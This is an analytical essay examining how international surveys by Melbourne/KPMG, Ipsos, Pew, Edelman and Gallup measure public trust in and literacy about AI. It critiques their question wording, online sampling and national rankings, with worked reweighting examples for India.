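# What international AI trust and literacy rankings measure, and whether policy should target them

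## What are international AI trust and literacy rankings?

International AI trust and literacy rankings order countries by how much their people say they trust artificial intelligence (AI), or how well they say they understand it. Nearly all come from opinion surveys. One of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It was conducted under a partnership between the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The share of respondents willing to trust AI systems was 79% in Nigeria, 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland, the lowest of all the countries.

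A gap of fifty points could reflect a real difference in attitude, with Nigerians more willing than Finns or Japanese to depend on AI. But people in these countries may also have had different systems in mind. For instance, Gillespie and colleagues asked about a quarter of their respondents about AI in healthcare, and only 18% of that group had any experience of it, so the others had to imagine it. The respondents may also differ in background. The survey ran online, and 78% of the Nigerian sample had a university degree, against 35% of the Finnish one. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples from emerging economies contain too many graduates, but report that the country differences remain after controlling for age and education. Finally, people may read the question differently or have different habits in answering it, so they might choose "somewhat willing" out of politeness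 in one country and as a considered judgement in another.

A survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives some reason to doubt the simplest reading. Pew asked adults in 25 countries about AI in early 2025, and interviewed Nigerians face to face. Its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) found that 32% of Nigerians had heard or read nothing at all about AI, and 20% were more excited than concerned about it. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because excitement and trust are different. But Pew's four-point difference alone would not suggest that Nigeria and Japan stand at opposite ends of a world ranking.

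The percentages also make the gap look starker than the underlying answers do. Respondents in the Melbourne study used a seven-point scale, and 79% in Nigeria and 25% in Finland answered on the willing side of the midpoint. The average score was 5.3 in Nigeria, a little above "somewhat willing" to trust AI, and 3.2 in Finland, close to "somewhat unwilling". The difference is large, but neither average is at an extreme of the scale.

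### Who publishes the figures, and who pays

Several other surveys also compare attitudes to AI across countries. Ipsos, a French market-research company, runs a yearly AI Monitor, which asks people whether they agree with statements about AI products. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) discusses the British results from a survey of 32 countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports awareness of AI, excitement or concern about it, and trust in governments to regulate it, but not trust in AI itself.

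Edelman, an American public-relations firm, asks about trust in AI. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put it at 72% in China and 32% in the United States. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a five-country poll from October 2025, put it at 87% and 32%. The 15-point difference in China is at least as likely to come from a difference between the two samples as from a rapid change in Chinese opinion while American opinion stayed the same.

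Gallup, another American pollster, came late to the subject and is using questions in its 2026 World Poll to try to collect standardised global data. Lau and Nugroho argue in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no such data exist yet. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gathers results from Ipsos, Pew, the Melbourne team and others. Existing AI literacy rankings depend mostly on what people say about themselves. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, plans to test AI literacy directly in 2029, through its PISA assessment of 15-year-olds.

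| Publisher | What it claims to measure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG (Gillespie and colleagues), 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI systems; self-reported knowledge and skill | KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 32 countries | Excitement, nervousness, understanding and trust in companies that use AI | Ipsos, as its own publication |
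| Pew (Poushter and colleagues), 25 countries | Awareness, concern or excitement, trust in regulators | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Gallup World Poll (Lau and Nugroho), over 140 countries | Awareness, use and attitudes | Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft |
| Edelman, 5 countries in October 2025 | Trust in AI, from one question | Edelman |
| AI Index (Stanford HAI), over 30 countries | Nothing of its own; it compiles other surveys | Stanford, with an appeal for gifts |
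| OECD, PISA 2029 | What 15-year-olds can do in AI-related tasks | Participating governments |

The list is not complete. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed people in 21 countries, 19 of them by telephone, with about a thousand people each in Nigeria and Japan (*2025 AI Survey Methodology*). Ipsos also runs a separate 21-country survey for Google (Ipsos, 2026).

Several of the companies that pay for these surveys sell AI or related services. Google and Microsoft sell AI. KPMG sells assurance, and the Melbourne study found that most people would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as independent third-party assurance. Edelman advises companies on their reputations, and its head, Richard Edelman (2025), wrote about the October poll in *Fortune* and described public unease as part of the "soft underbelly of the AI boom". None of this shows that anyone distorted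 a result, and the Melbourne researchers state that they worked independently. Commercial interests are more likely to affect how the results are framed. A firm that sells AI, or advice about it, has reason to treat low trust as an obstacle to remove, and the commentary often treats it that way. Ipsos, for example, closes its British analysis with advice to businesses and policymakers on how to build trust.

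Many of these products are called an "index", which is a little misleading. A composite index such as the UN's Human Development Index combines several measurements (life expectancy, schooling and income) by a published formula. Most AI "indices" are surveys, and their rankings come from sorting countries by their answers to one question or a short set of questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* collects seven rounds of online deliberation with more than 6,000 people. The WIN World AI Index, the subject of Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), is a survey of 40,000 consumers.

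Journalists often do the ranking. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page links to a story headlined "Australian workers lead the world in mistrust of AI". The headline is based on the finding that 30% of Australians think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of the 47 countries. That figure doesn't measure trust, and France, Germany, Japan and Finland all had lower average trust scores than Australia. Even on benefits and risks, the Dutch average was slightly below Australia's, so Australia ranks last only when countries are compared by percentage rather than average score.

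Whether a country comes last also depends on which other countries are included. In the AI Index, the United States has the least trust in its own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%. When Pew asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the American figure was 44%, and five of the 25 countries came lower, including Greece at 22%. Compiling results can also introduce errors. On the web page for the same AI Index chapter, Stanford HAI gives Singapore's figure as 81% in the text and 91% in the chart description.

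### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a system, for example by relying on its output, because one expects it to perform well. A driver trusts a satnav when they enter an unfamiliar city without a map because they expect it to find the way. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the satnav and the company behind it that make this trust deserved, such as current maps and careful handling of location data. Perceived trustworthiness is what the driver believes about those qualities, which can be wrong. Reliance is the observable act of following the system, such as taking the turn shown on the screen.

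How much people trust a technology can easily differ from how much they use it. A courier may follow the satnav without trusting it because the employer insists, while someone who never drives may trust it completely.

In the Melbourne data, 58% of people saw AI systems as trustworthy but only 46% were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk, since trusting a system exposes a person to harm and thinking well of it does not. The two measures are closely related (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match), but countries that score the same on one can differ on the other. Japan and Israel both averaged 4.4 out of 7 for perceived trustworthiness, while on trust Israel scored 4.1 and Japan 3.5. Neither measure shows whether people actually rely on AI. Gillespie and colleagues use "reliance" to mean how willing people say they are to rely on AI, and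 an online questionnaire cannot establish whether they then do so.

The surveys also leave out system reliability, which is how often an AI performs correctly. For the satnav, this would be the share of trips with a correct route. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a country's trust is too high, too low or matched to what the systems can do, which researchers who study people working with machines call "calibrated" trust.

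### What a questionnaire measures

Since a single question is a noisy instrument, researchers usually ask several and average the answers. They then check internal consistency, which is how closely the items vary together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation *r* between them,

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

Seven items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.88. Survey researchers commonly call this consistency between items "reliability" and treat an alpha of at least 0.7 or 0.8 as acceptable. The scales in the Melbourne study had alphas between 0.81 and 0.96, so they meet either threshold.

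However, a high alpha does not show what the items have in common. Suppose a teacher writes a mathematics test as ten long word problems in difficult English. Pupils who solve one will tend to solve the others, so alpha will be high, but the test may well be measuring reading. It would then be internally consistent but lack construct validity, the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is named after. Alpha also rises with the number of items. At an average correlation of 0.3, seven items yield 0.75 and fourteen yield 0.86, though the extra items don't make it any clearer what the questionnaire measures.

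For AI trust the danger is considerable, because both words are vague. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures "AI trust" mainly as trust in AI brands to do the right thing, which is closer to an opinion of OpenAI or Google than to a willingness to depend on a machine. People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Before settling its questions, Gallup held trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT", and that an abstract definition confused people more than it helped. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, advises countries that want to measure AI use to ask about specific activities or domains rather than AI in the abstract. The Melbourne team had partly addressed this problem by describing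 a particular application to most respondents before asking whether they trusted it.

Literacy has a similar problem, because it can be self-reported or tested. Self-reported AI literacy is how well people say they understand and can use AI. Tested AI literacy is how well they do on questions or tasks with right and wrong answers. In the Melbourne study, 74% of people in emerging economies and 51% in advanced ones believed they could use AI effectively, a gap of 23 points. The same people were also asked whether three common technologies, such as social media and facial recognition, use AI. On that small test, the gap was nine points, 70% to 61%. The two measures cover different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that emerging economies' lead in self-reported literacy partly reflects greater confidence.

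### Four conditions for acting on a ranking

A government has a case for acting on its position in one of these rankings only if four separate conditions are all met.

1. **The score measures the thing it is named after.** A trust score has to reflect willingness to depend on AI, and not general cheerfulness about technology. A literacy score has to reflect what people know and can do.

2. **The scores are comparable across countries.** Two people with the same attitude should get the same score wherever they live and whatever language they answer in, and the samples should resemble the populations. There are warning signs here. In the Melbourne study 80% of people in emerging economies used AI at least every few months, against 58% in advanced ones. Microsoft's estimates for early 2026, in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), run the other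 way: 15.4% of working-age people in developing countries had used generative AI, against 27.5% in developed ones. The definitions and periods differ, but it is hard to see how they alone could reverse the order. Sampling seems the likelier cause, and Stanford HAI cautions that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated.

3. **A higher score is better.** This is a judgement about values as well as facts, and the rankings tend to assume it. Yet two in three employees in the Melbourne study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about the limits of the systems and become more considered. If so, the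 fall was an improvement.

4. **Policy can move the thing itself, and not only the score.** An advertising campaign might raise the number of people who say they trust AI and leave both the systems and people's use of them as they were. A short course might do the same for self-reported literacy, by making people more confident and no more skilled. Nor is it clear that trust is the lever that its advocates take it to be. Edelman presents trust as what powers the adoption of AI, and people who trust AI do use it more. But in Edelman's own poll, in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people whom generative AI had helped to understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. That is what one would expect if useful experience comes first and trust follows from it.

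## What do the trust surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

The Melbourne study's trust score is the average of seven answers. Each question begins "How willing are you to", and the topics include relying on an AI system's output, sharing personal information so that the system can perform a service, and simply trusting AI systems. Of the questions pollsters ask about AI, these come closest to the definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, because relying on a system and giving it personal data both expose people to harm.

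Relying on an AI system's output and sharing information with it make a person vulnerable to different parties. Someone who acts on an automated diagnosis depends on the software, while someone who hands over medical records depends mostly on the hospital. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people would share information with healthcare AI and 48% would rely on its output, and they suggest that people expect to share information whenever they receive care. If so, the trust score for healthcare AI partly measures trust in hospitals.

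Nine more statements cover perceived trustworthiness. Each begins "I believe most AI applications", and people agree or disagree that the applications, for example, produce accurate output or are safe and secure. The answers differ a good deal by topic. Across all countries, 65% of people thought well of the technical ability of AI systems and 52% thought them safe and ethical. In Finland, half thought the systems provide a helpful service and a third thought them safe and secure to use. A government responding to Finnish opinion would learn more from those two figures than from their average.

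### One score from four descriptions

Before asking these questions, the researchers gave everyone a short definition of AI. They then randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI systems in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in human resources (hiring and promotion). Each person read a description of their subject and answered questions about it. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

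Because respondents were randomly assigned a description, the ten-point gap between healthcare and human resources must come almost entirely from the descriptions, which differ in more than their subject. The healthcare text describes a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which implies that it does improve diagnosis, and adds that doctors use the output to inform their decisions. A respondent who trusts doctors has good reason to answer "willing" without thinking much about the software. Gillespie and colleagues also attribute the healthcare result partly to general trust in medical professionals. The human-resources text describes its system about as favourably, but puts a manager in charge.

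A country's published score pools the four groups, so it measures trust in a mixture of AI uses that the researchers chose. The mixture is the same in every country, which is what matters for a ranking. But because the respondents were split, only about 250 people per country answered about each use. That gives the result for any one use a margin of error of about six points either way, even if the sample is otherwise perfect.

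The percentages also depend on which answers count as willing. Gillespie and colleagues include everyone who answered "somewhat willing" or higher, which makes 46% of people willing to trust AI and 35% unwilling. The other 19% chose the midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling". The study's summary combines the unwilling and midpoint groups and reports that 54% are "wary" of trusting AI. From the same answers, it could also have reported that the willing outnumber the unwilling by 11 percentage points.

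Countries can change rank for the same reason. Hungary and South Korea both have an average trust score of 4.1 out of 7, but more than half of Hungarians count as willing to trust, compared with 44% of South Koreans. A ranking by percentage therefore puts the two countries 14 places apart.

### The system, its maker, its user and its regulator

The other surveys mostly use single questions, and many of them are about people, brands or governments rather than AI systems. For its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 people under 75 online in 32 countries in March and April 2026. In a separate survey of whom people trust, the Global Trustworthiness Index, Ipsos (2026) added AI chatbots and tech entrepreneurs to a list headed by doctors, scientists and teachers. Laughlin's *AI Trust Report 2026* presents Morning Consult's continuous polling on AI brands, with 700 to 5,000 interviews a month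 for each brand in each country. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers governments that use AI, while Poushter and colleagues at Pew asked about governments that regulate it.

| Object | Survey | What people judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Gillespie and colleagues | Their own willingness to rely on it, share data with it and trust it | Seven points, from completely unwilling to completely willing |
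| System | Ipsos, AI Monitor | Whether AI will avoid discrimination and bias | Agree or disagree |
| System | Ipsos, Trustworthiness Index | AI chatbots | Trustworthy or untrustworthy |
| Maker | Ipsos, Trustworthiness Index | Tech entrepreneurs | Trustworthy or untrustworthy |
| Maker | Laughlin | Whether an AI brand will do the right thing | A lot, some, not much, not at all, don't know |
| User | Ipsos, AI Monitor | Whether companies that use AI will protect personal data | Agree or disagree |
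| User | OECD | Whether AI will make public services better, and be fair and transparent | Include neutral and "do not know" |
| Regulator | Poushter and colleagues | Whether one's own country, the EU, the US or China will regulate AI effectively | A lot, some, not too much, none |

Edelman's single question, on trust in AI, also has the system as its object.

Even among questions about AI systems, wording can more than double the share of people who express trust. In the AI Monitor, 55% of people on average trusted AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people". In the Trustworthiness Index, from the same company in the same year, 23% found AI chatbots trustworthy and 40% found them untrustworthy. The surveys covered different sets of countries, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points. The AI Monitor statement is only about impartiality, which people may well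 expect from a machine. The Trustworthiness Index asks about chatbots as a whole, alongside doctors and teachers. It also allows people to be undecided, and 37% rated chatbots neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

Trust in AI also looks higher when it is compared with trust in something less popular. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports high confidence in chatbots among some 4,000 participants in CIP's online dialogues, who trusted chatbots more than their own elected representatives. The Ipsos index, despite its seemingly opposite finding, also put chatbots above politicians, who came last at 13%. Trusting chatbots more than politicians therefore does not necessarily mean having high confidence in them.

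People's views of AI's makers are also hard to summarise. In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) described the makers in its headline as "even less trusted". A month later, 31% of respondents to the Ipsos index rated tech entrepreneurs trustworthy and 25% untrustworthy, which put them well ahead of the chatbots and of business leaders in general (24% trustworthy). The United States, where many of the best-known entrepreneurs live, was an exception, with 22% finding them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy. "Tech entrepreneur" is a broad term, and someone in Jakarta or Warsaw may think of a local founder rather than the head of OpenAI. Morning Consult avoids this problem by naming brands, but "do the right thing" could refer to prices, politics or the treatment of staff as easily as to AI.

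Ipsos' item on companies reads "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". On average, 47% agreed. The item asks only about privacy, and it covers any company that uses AI, which by now includes most banks, insurers and supermarkets. Journalists and officials can easily mistake it for a question about AI firms. Gillespie and colleagues asked about confidence in various bodies to "develop and use" AI in the public interest, which combines makers and users. Respondents had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments.

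The OECD found that most people were sceptical of AI in the public sector. They were more willing to believe that it will improve services than that it will be fair, transparent and careful with personal information. Many chose a neutral answer or "do not know", and the OECD suggests that they lacked the information or experience to judge. Individuals who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about the government's use of AI, but the OECD found this link to be weaker when comparing countries. So a country with high trust in its institutions will not necessarily top a ranking of trust in government AI.

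Answers to questions about regulators largely reflect politics. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In most of the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues likewise found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting than others. A change of government could presumably move a country several places in this ranking without any change in AI or the rules for it. In its 2025 edition, Ipsos also asked whether governments would regulate AI responsibly, but it dropped the question from the 2026 edition.

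Some of the survey questions that commentators cite as evidence about trust are about feelings. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and, separately, whether such products make them excited. A person can agree with both, and in India at least 42% must have, since 79% were excited and 63% were nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) makes the same point about the world as a whole. Pew made people choose whether they were more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The two formats produce very different national figures, as the comparison of countries below shows, though neither is wrong.

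Two new statements in the AI Monitor are harder to defend because each contains two claims. One is "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work", which 31% agreed with on average. People who trust the tools but still check their work have to disagree, and so do people who don't trust them at all. The other is "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway". In India, 63% agreed with the first and 67% with the second, so at least 30% of the sample agreed with both. A person could consistently agree with both by trusting the tools on most days and not checking on those days, but it seems more likely that many people were responding to a general sentiment about AI tools than to the precise words.

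Ipsos got an even stranger result when it asked how people would react if they knew that advertisers influenced a generative AI tool's answers. On average, 46% would trust the information less and 19% would trust it more. In India, 54% would trust it more and 20% less. Some respondents may have taken a well-known brand's involvement as a guarantee of quality, or misunderstood the question. Anyone who takes India's high trust scores at face value should be able to explain this result.

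### Five countries in six questions

The table below compares Nigeria, India, South Korea, the United States and Japan. Ipsos did not survey Nigeria for the AI Monitor.

| | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | AI will not discriminate (Ipsos) | Companies using AI will protect my data (Ipsos) | AI makes me nervous (Ipsos) | More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Poushter and colleagues) |
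|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | – | – | – | 24% | 46% |
| India | 76% | 80% | 74% | 63% | 19% | 89% |
| South Korea | 44% | 52% | 36% | 40% | 16% | 55% |
| United States | 41% | 41% | 34% | 64% | 50% | 44% |
| Japan | 28% | 42% | 30% | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Nigeria has the highest score of all 47 countries for trust in AI systems, but comes 19th of 25 in Pew's survey for trust in its own country as a regulator. Nigerians doubt the ability of their own state rather than regulation in general, since 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the European Union. Indians had more trust in their own country, with 89% trusting India, 64% the United States and 27% China. A ranking of "trust in AI regulation" would therefore need to specify whose regulation it measures, which few newspaper summaries do.

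In South Korea, enthusiasm for AI is evidently different from trust in the companies that use it. South Koreans are among the most excited people in the Ipsos survey, at 74%, and only 16% told Pew that they were mainly concerned. Yet only 36% trust companies that use AI with their data, two points more than Americans, who are among the least excited. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 South Koreans, with a margin of error of five points, so the two-point gap is too small to show a difference between the countries.

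Japan is the most puzzling case. It is next to last in the Melbourne ranking of trust, but it also has the second-lowest share of nervous people in the Ipsos survey, after Israel. The Melbourne team also asked about emotions, and 70% of its Japanese respondents felt worried about AI, compared with 43% of its Chinese respondents. In the Ipsos survey, however, the Japanese were less nervous than the Chinese (31% against 40%).

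Differences in the questions are a likelier explanation than sampling or a change in opinion. The Melbourne team asked how worried people felt, on a five-point scale, and counted everyone from "moderately" up as worried. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI products made them nervous, and someone with moderate worries might well disagree. If many Japanese respondents chose "moderately", they would count as worried in the first survey but as calm in the second. Translation may also contribute, since "worried" and "nervous" may not be equally strong words in Japanese and Chinese. Sampling is a less likely explanation because both surveys ran online and both describe their Japanese samples as broadly representative. Opinion may have changed in the 15 months or so between the surveys, but it is unlikely to have changed that much in one country and so little in the other.

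India has the fifth-highest share of nervous people in the Ipsos survey but the second-lowest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's. Part of the difference comes from the question format, because an Indian who is both excited and nervous counts towards the 63% who are nervous in Ipsos' survey but falls into Pew's "equally" category, which took 39%. Another part comes from the roughly one in four Indian respondents who did not answer Pew's question. Pew's three categories add up to 74% in India and 80% in Nigeria, compared with 98% or 99% in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

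The Ipsos survey includes a matching statement about people, which gives a useful baseline for trust in AI. In India, 81% of respondents agreed that they trusted *people* not to discriminate, compared with 38% in the United States, 35% in South Korea and 28% in Japan. (The summary chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes this item under the title "Global opinions on products and services using AI", although the item is about people.) Indians therefore trust AI and people almost equally, at 80% and 81%, while trust in AI is 14 points higher than trust in people in Japan and 17 points higher in South Korea. India has the highest trust in AI of the four countries, but the lowest relative to trust in people. Neither order is the correct one. Nobody ranks countries by the relative figures, though a bank might prefer them if it wants to know whether customers would accept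 an automated loan decision in place of a human one.

### Who answers

India leads the Ipsos table on both trust items and comes second in the Melbourne ranking. This agreement is weaker evidence than two surveys by independent teams would normally provide, because both teams interviewed people who are online and have agreed to take surveys, so their results could easily share the same error.

Dynata, a company that maintains panels of survey respondents, supplied the Melbourne samples of 1,001 to 1,098 people per country. The researchers matched the samples to official statistics on age, gender and region to within five percentage points, with some exceptions, and removed people who rushed or failed attention checks. These precautions are sensible, but the samples are still not random, because people who never joined a panel could not be selected.

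Some of the irregularities in the samples matter less than they seem to. In the United Arab Emirates, 68% of the respondents were men, which looks alarming. However, the population itself is heavily male, because of the many migrant workers, and Gillespie and colleagues do not list the Emirates among the countries where they missed their targets for gender or age. (They could not find reliable data on location there.)

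People over 65 were underrepresented in eight countries: China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye. In Greece they made up 16% of the sample when they should have made up 27%. Pew found that 59% of Greeks over 50 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 18% of those under 35, one of the widest age gaps in its survey. If people under 35 had filled all 11 missing percentage points, the national figure would shift by 0.11 × 41, or about 4.5 points. That is enough to reorder countries with similar scores in a ranking, but not to move Greece from one end to the other.

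Education is a much bigger problem. In the Indian sample, 87% of people were graduates (47% with an undergraduate degree and 40% with a postgraduate one), and 1% had not got beyond lower secondary school. Ipsos warns that its own respondents in 15 of its 32 countries, including India, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and that the results there should be treated as the views of the population's more "connected" part. It gives no such warning for Japan, South Korea or the United States. Comparing India with Japan in either survey therefore means comparing a well-connected minority with something close to a whole country.

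Pew's samples, by contrast, can include people without an internet connection. Its interviewers met people face to face in India and Nigeria and telephoned them in Japan and South Korea. In the United States it uses an online panel, but it recruits members by writing to random addresses from a postal file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and it interviews some of them by telephone. But Poushter and colleagues report that the American panel's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined to join or dropped out, is 3%. People may also give more polite answers to an interviewer on the doorstep than on a web form.

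The effect is clear in India. In the Melbourne study, 92% of Indian respondents said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months, tied with Nigeria for the highest figure. Pew began its fieldwork as the Melbourne team was finishing, and found that 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% a little, and 35% nothing at all. The rest did not answer.

The two figures cannot both describe the adult population of India. People who intentionally use AI tools have presumably heard of AI, so at most 46% of Indian adults could be users, or 65% if everyone who gave no answer had heard of it. A few people may use a chatbot without knowing the term "artificial intelligence", or without recognising it in the language of the interview, but an implausible number would have to do so to close a gap of at least 27 points. The 92% is probably a fair estimate for graduates on an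 Indian survey panel, but weak evidence about Indian adults in general.

The same error probably raises India's trust score to some extent, because the people whom online panels can reach seem to trust AI more than others do. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, university-educated and better-paid people report more trust in AI. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. In Greece, for example, 20% of near-constant internet users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who go online less often.

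### Reweighting the Indian sample

The usual remedy is to reweight the sample so that answers from under-represented groups count for more. For India, this requires knowing the true share of graduates. In the 2011 census, the last one completed, about 8% of people aged 15 and over were graduates. The share has risen since, so 15% is a reasonable and fairly generous figure for the example.

The calculation also requires the trust levels of graduates and non-graduates within the Indian sample, for which one has to assume a gap. Call the gap *d*, in percentage points, and the true share of graduates *p*. The sample has 87% graduates and 76% of it is willing to trust AI. Changing the share of graduates from 0.87 to *p* then gives a reweighted score of

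*T* = 76 − (0.87 − *p*) × *d*.

With *p* at 0.15, the bracket is 0.72, so each ten-point gap in trust between graduates and others lowers India's score by about seven points. If graduates are 20 points more trusting, about 79% of them and 59% of non-graduates must be willing to trust AI to produce the observed 76%. Reweighting gives 0.15 × 79 + 0.85 × 59, or about 62%. India would then drop from second place to around sixth or seventh in the Melbourne ranking if the other countries' scores stayed the same, though not all of them would, because Nigeria's sample has a similar problem. With a 30-point gap, India's score would be 54%. Using the census figure of 8% for *p* would lower these results by only another one or two points.

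Education alone does not explain India's high position. For India to fall to South Korea's 44%, the gap between Indian graduates and non-graduates would have to be about 44 points, which is larger than the published findings suggest. So less educated Indians with internet access probably report more trust in AI than the average South Korean.

Reweighting also makes the estimate much less precise. The Indian sample contains only about 130 people without a degree, and they have to represent 85% of the country. Each of them therefore gets a weight of 6.5, while each graduate gets a weight of about 0.17. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the number of respondents by the average squared weight. Here that is 1,000 / (0.87 × 0.17² + 0.13 × 6.5²), or about 180, so the reweighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 180 equally weighted interviews.

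More seriously, reweighting assumes that the 130 resemble the people they represent. The figure for AI use can test this assumption. If 92% of the sample uses AI and graduates are, say, 15 points ahead of the rest, then about 94% of graduates and 79% of non-graduates use it. Reweighting lowers the national figure to 81%, which is still well above 65%, the most that Pew's interviews allow.

The most extreme assumption is that every graduate in the sample uses AI. Graduates then account for 87 of the 92 points, and the other 5 points come from the 13% without degrees, of whom about 38.5% would be users. Reweighting the sample to 15% graduates gives 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 38.5, or about 48%. It takes this assumption, the widest gap the arithmetic permits, to bring the figure close to the 46% of Indians who told Pew that they had heard at least a little about AI. It is much more likely that non-graduates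 on an online panel are unlike non-graduates elsewhere in India. A shopkeeper without a degree who fills in web surveys has a smartphone, a data plan and some interest in answering questions about technology, so weighting by education cannot make his answers represent those of a farm labourer who has none of these.

### What the controls repair

Gillespie and colleagues reply that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, which answers the simplest version of the criticism well. In effect, an Indian still reports more trust than a Finn of the same age and education. The reweighting example leads to the same conclusion. But the test shows only that a difference remains, and the rankings that governments and newspapers quote still use the uncorrected percentages. This kind of analysis also normally assumes that education has the same effect on trust everywhere.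 If a degree is associated with much more trust in India than in Finland, the correction for India will be too small.

Statistical controls adjust the balance between groups of respondents, so they cannot correct for the absence of people who are offline and were never in the sample. A survey of gym members, for example, could control carefully for age and education and still be a poor guide to how much the country exercises. Ipsos implicitly concedes this when it warns that its Indian results reflect the connected part of the population, even though it weights the sample to census data.

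For the whole country, the trust score would be

*T* = *c* × *T*(online) + (1 − *c*) × *T*(offline),

where *c* is the share of adults whom an online panel can represent. The Melbourne data provide an estimate of *T*(online), and the controls may improve it. They contain no information about *T*(offline). If *c* is close to 1, as it is likely to be in Finland or South Korea, this hardly matters. If *c* were 0.5 and online trust were 62%, the national figure could be anywhere between 31% and 81%, depending on people whom nobody asked.

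Sending interviewers to those people would fill part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Over a third of Indian adults told Pew that they had heard nothing about AI. An interviewer could read them the Melbourne team's definition and description of AI and record an answer on the seven-point scale, but that answer probably wouldn't reflect an attitude they already held. "No opinion yet" may be the most accurate result for a large part of the population, and a ranking by percentage willing to trust AI cannot show it.

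## Do the answers measure trust or a general attitude to AI?

A ranking by trust could reflect general enthusiasm for AI instead, and even a perfect sample would not rule this out. Someone who finds AI exciting may say that they would rely on it, that it is accurate and that they approve of it, without having thought much about whether they would act on its output.

To test construct validity, researchers check whether the questions cover the concept and whether people understand them as intended (content), and whether the answers group together as the theory predicts (factor structure). They then check whether the scores correlate with measures of related concepts, but not too closely with measures of different ones. Finally, they check whether the scores predict what people do. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, went through similar stages to build a trust scale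 for medical AI. They note that the most cited trust scale in human-factors research was published without any evidence of its validity.

Most AI surveys allow few of these tests. A single question, such as Edelman's, has no factor structure to examine. The Melbourne study allows the most because the team used several items for each main concept and published many of the correlations.

### What people think the questions mean

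Gallup tested its draft questions in 48 trial interviews in November and December 2025. Local interviewers asked participants, including some who did not use AI, how they understood each question and arrived at an answer. Participants who took "AI" to mean chatbots often left out search tools, smart-home devices and business prediction systems. An abstract definition of AI as enabling computers to "do things that usually require human thinking" confused participants. Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and with the names of specific tools chosen for each country.

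The new definition is easier to understand, but it narrows AI to roughly what people already thought it was. People in different countries also hear different examples, so scores may differ only because the tools named in one country are better or better liked than those named in another.

Participants also resisted a question about whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African who proudly described ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee also feared that AI would kill people. Others were calm about their own prospects but worried about people starting their careers. Gallup now asks separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. It also first asks people whether they have heard of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes if they haven't.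 Forty-eight interviews are enough to find misunderstandings like these, but not to estimate how common they are.

Mixed feelings about AI appear to be common in the Melbourne data. Of all respondents, 68% felt at least moderately optimistic and 61% at least moderately worried, so at least 29% felt both. In emerging economies, at least 38% felt both.

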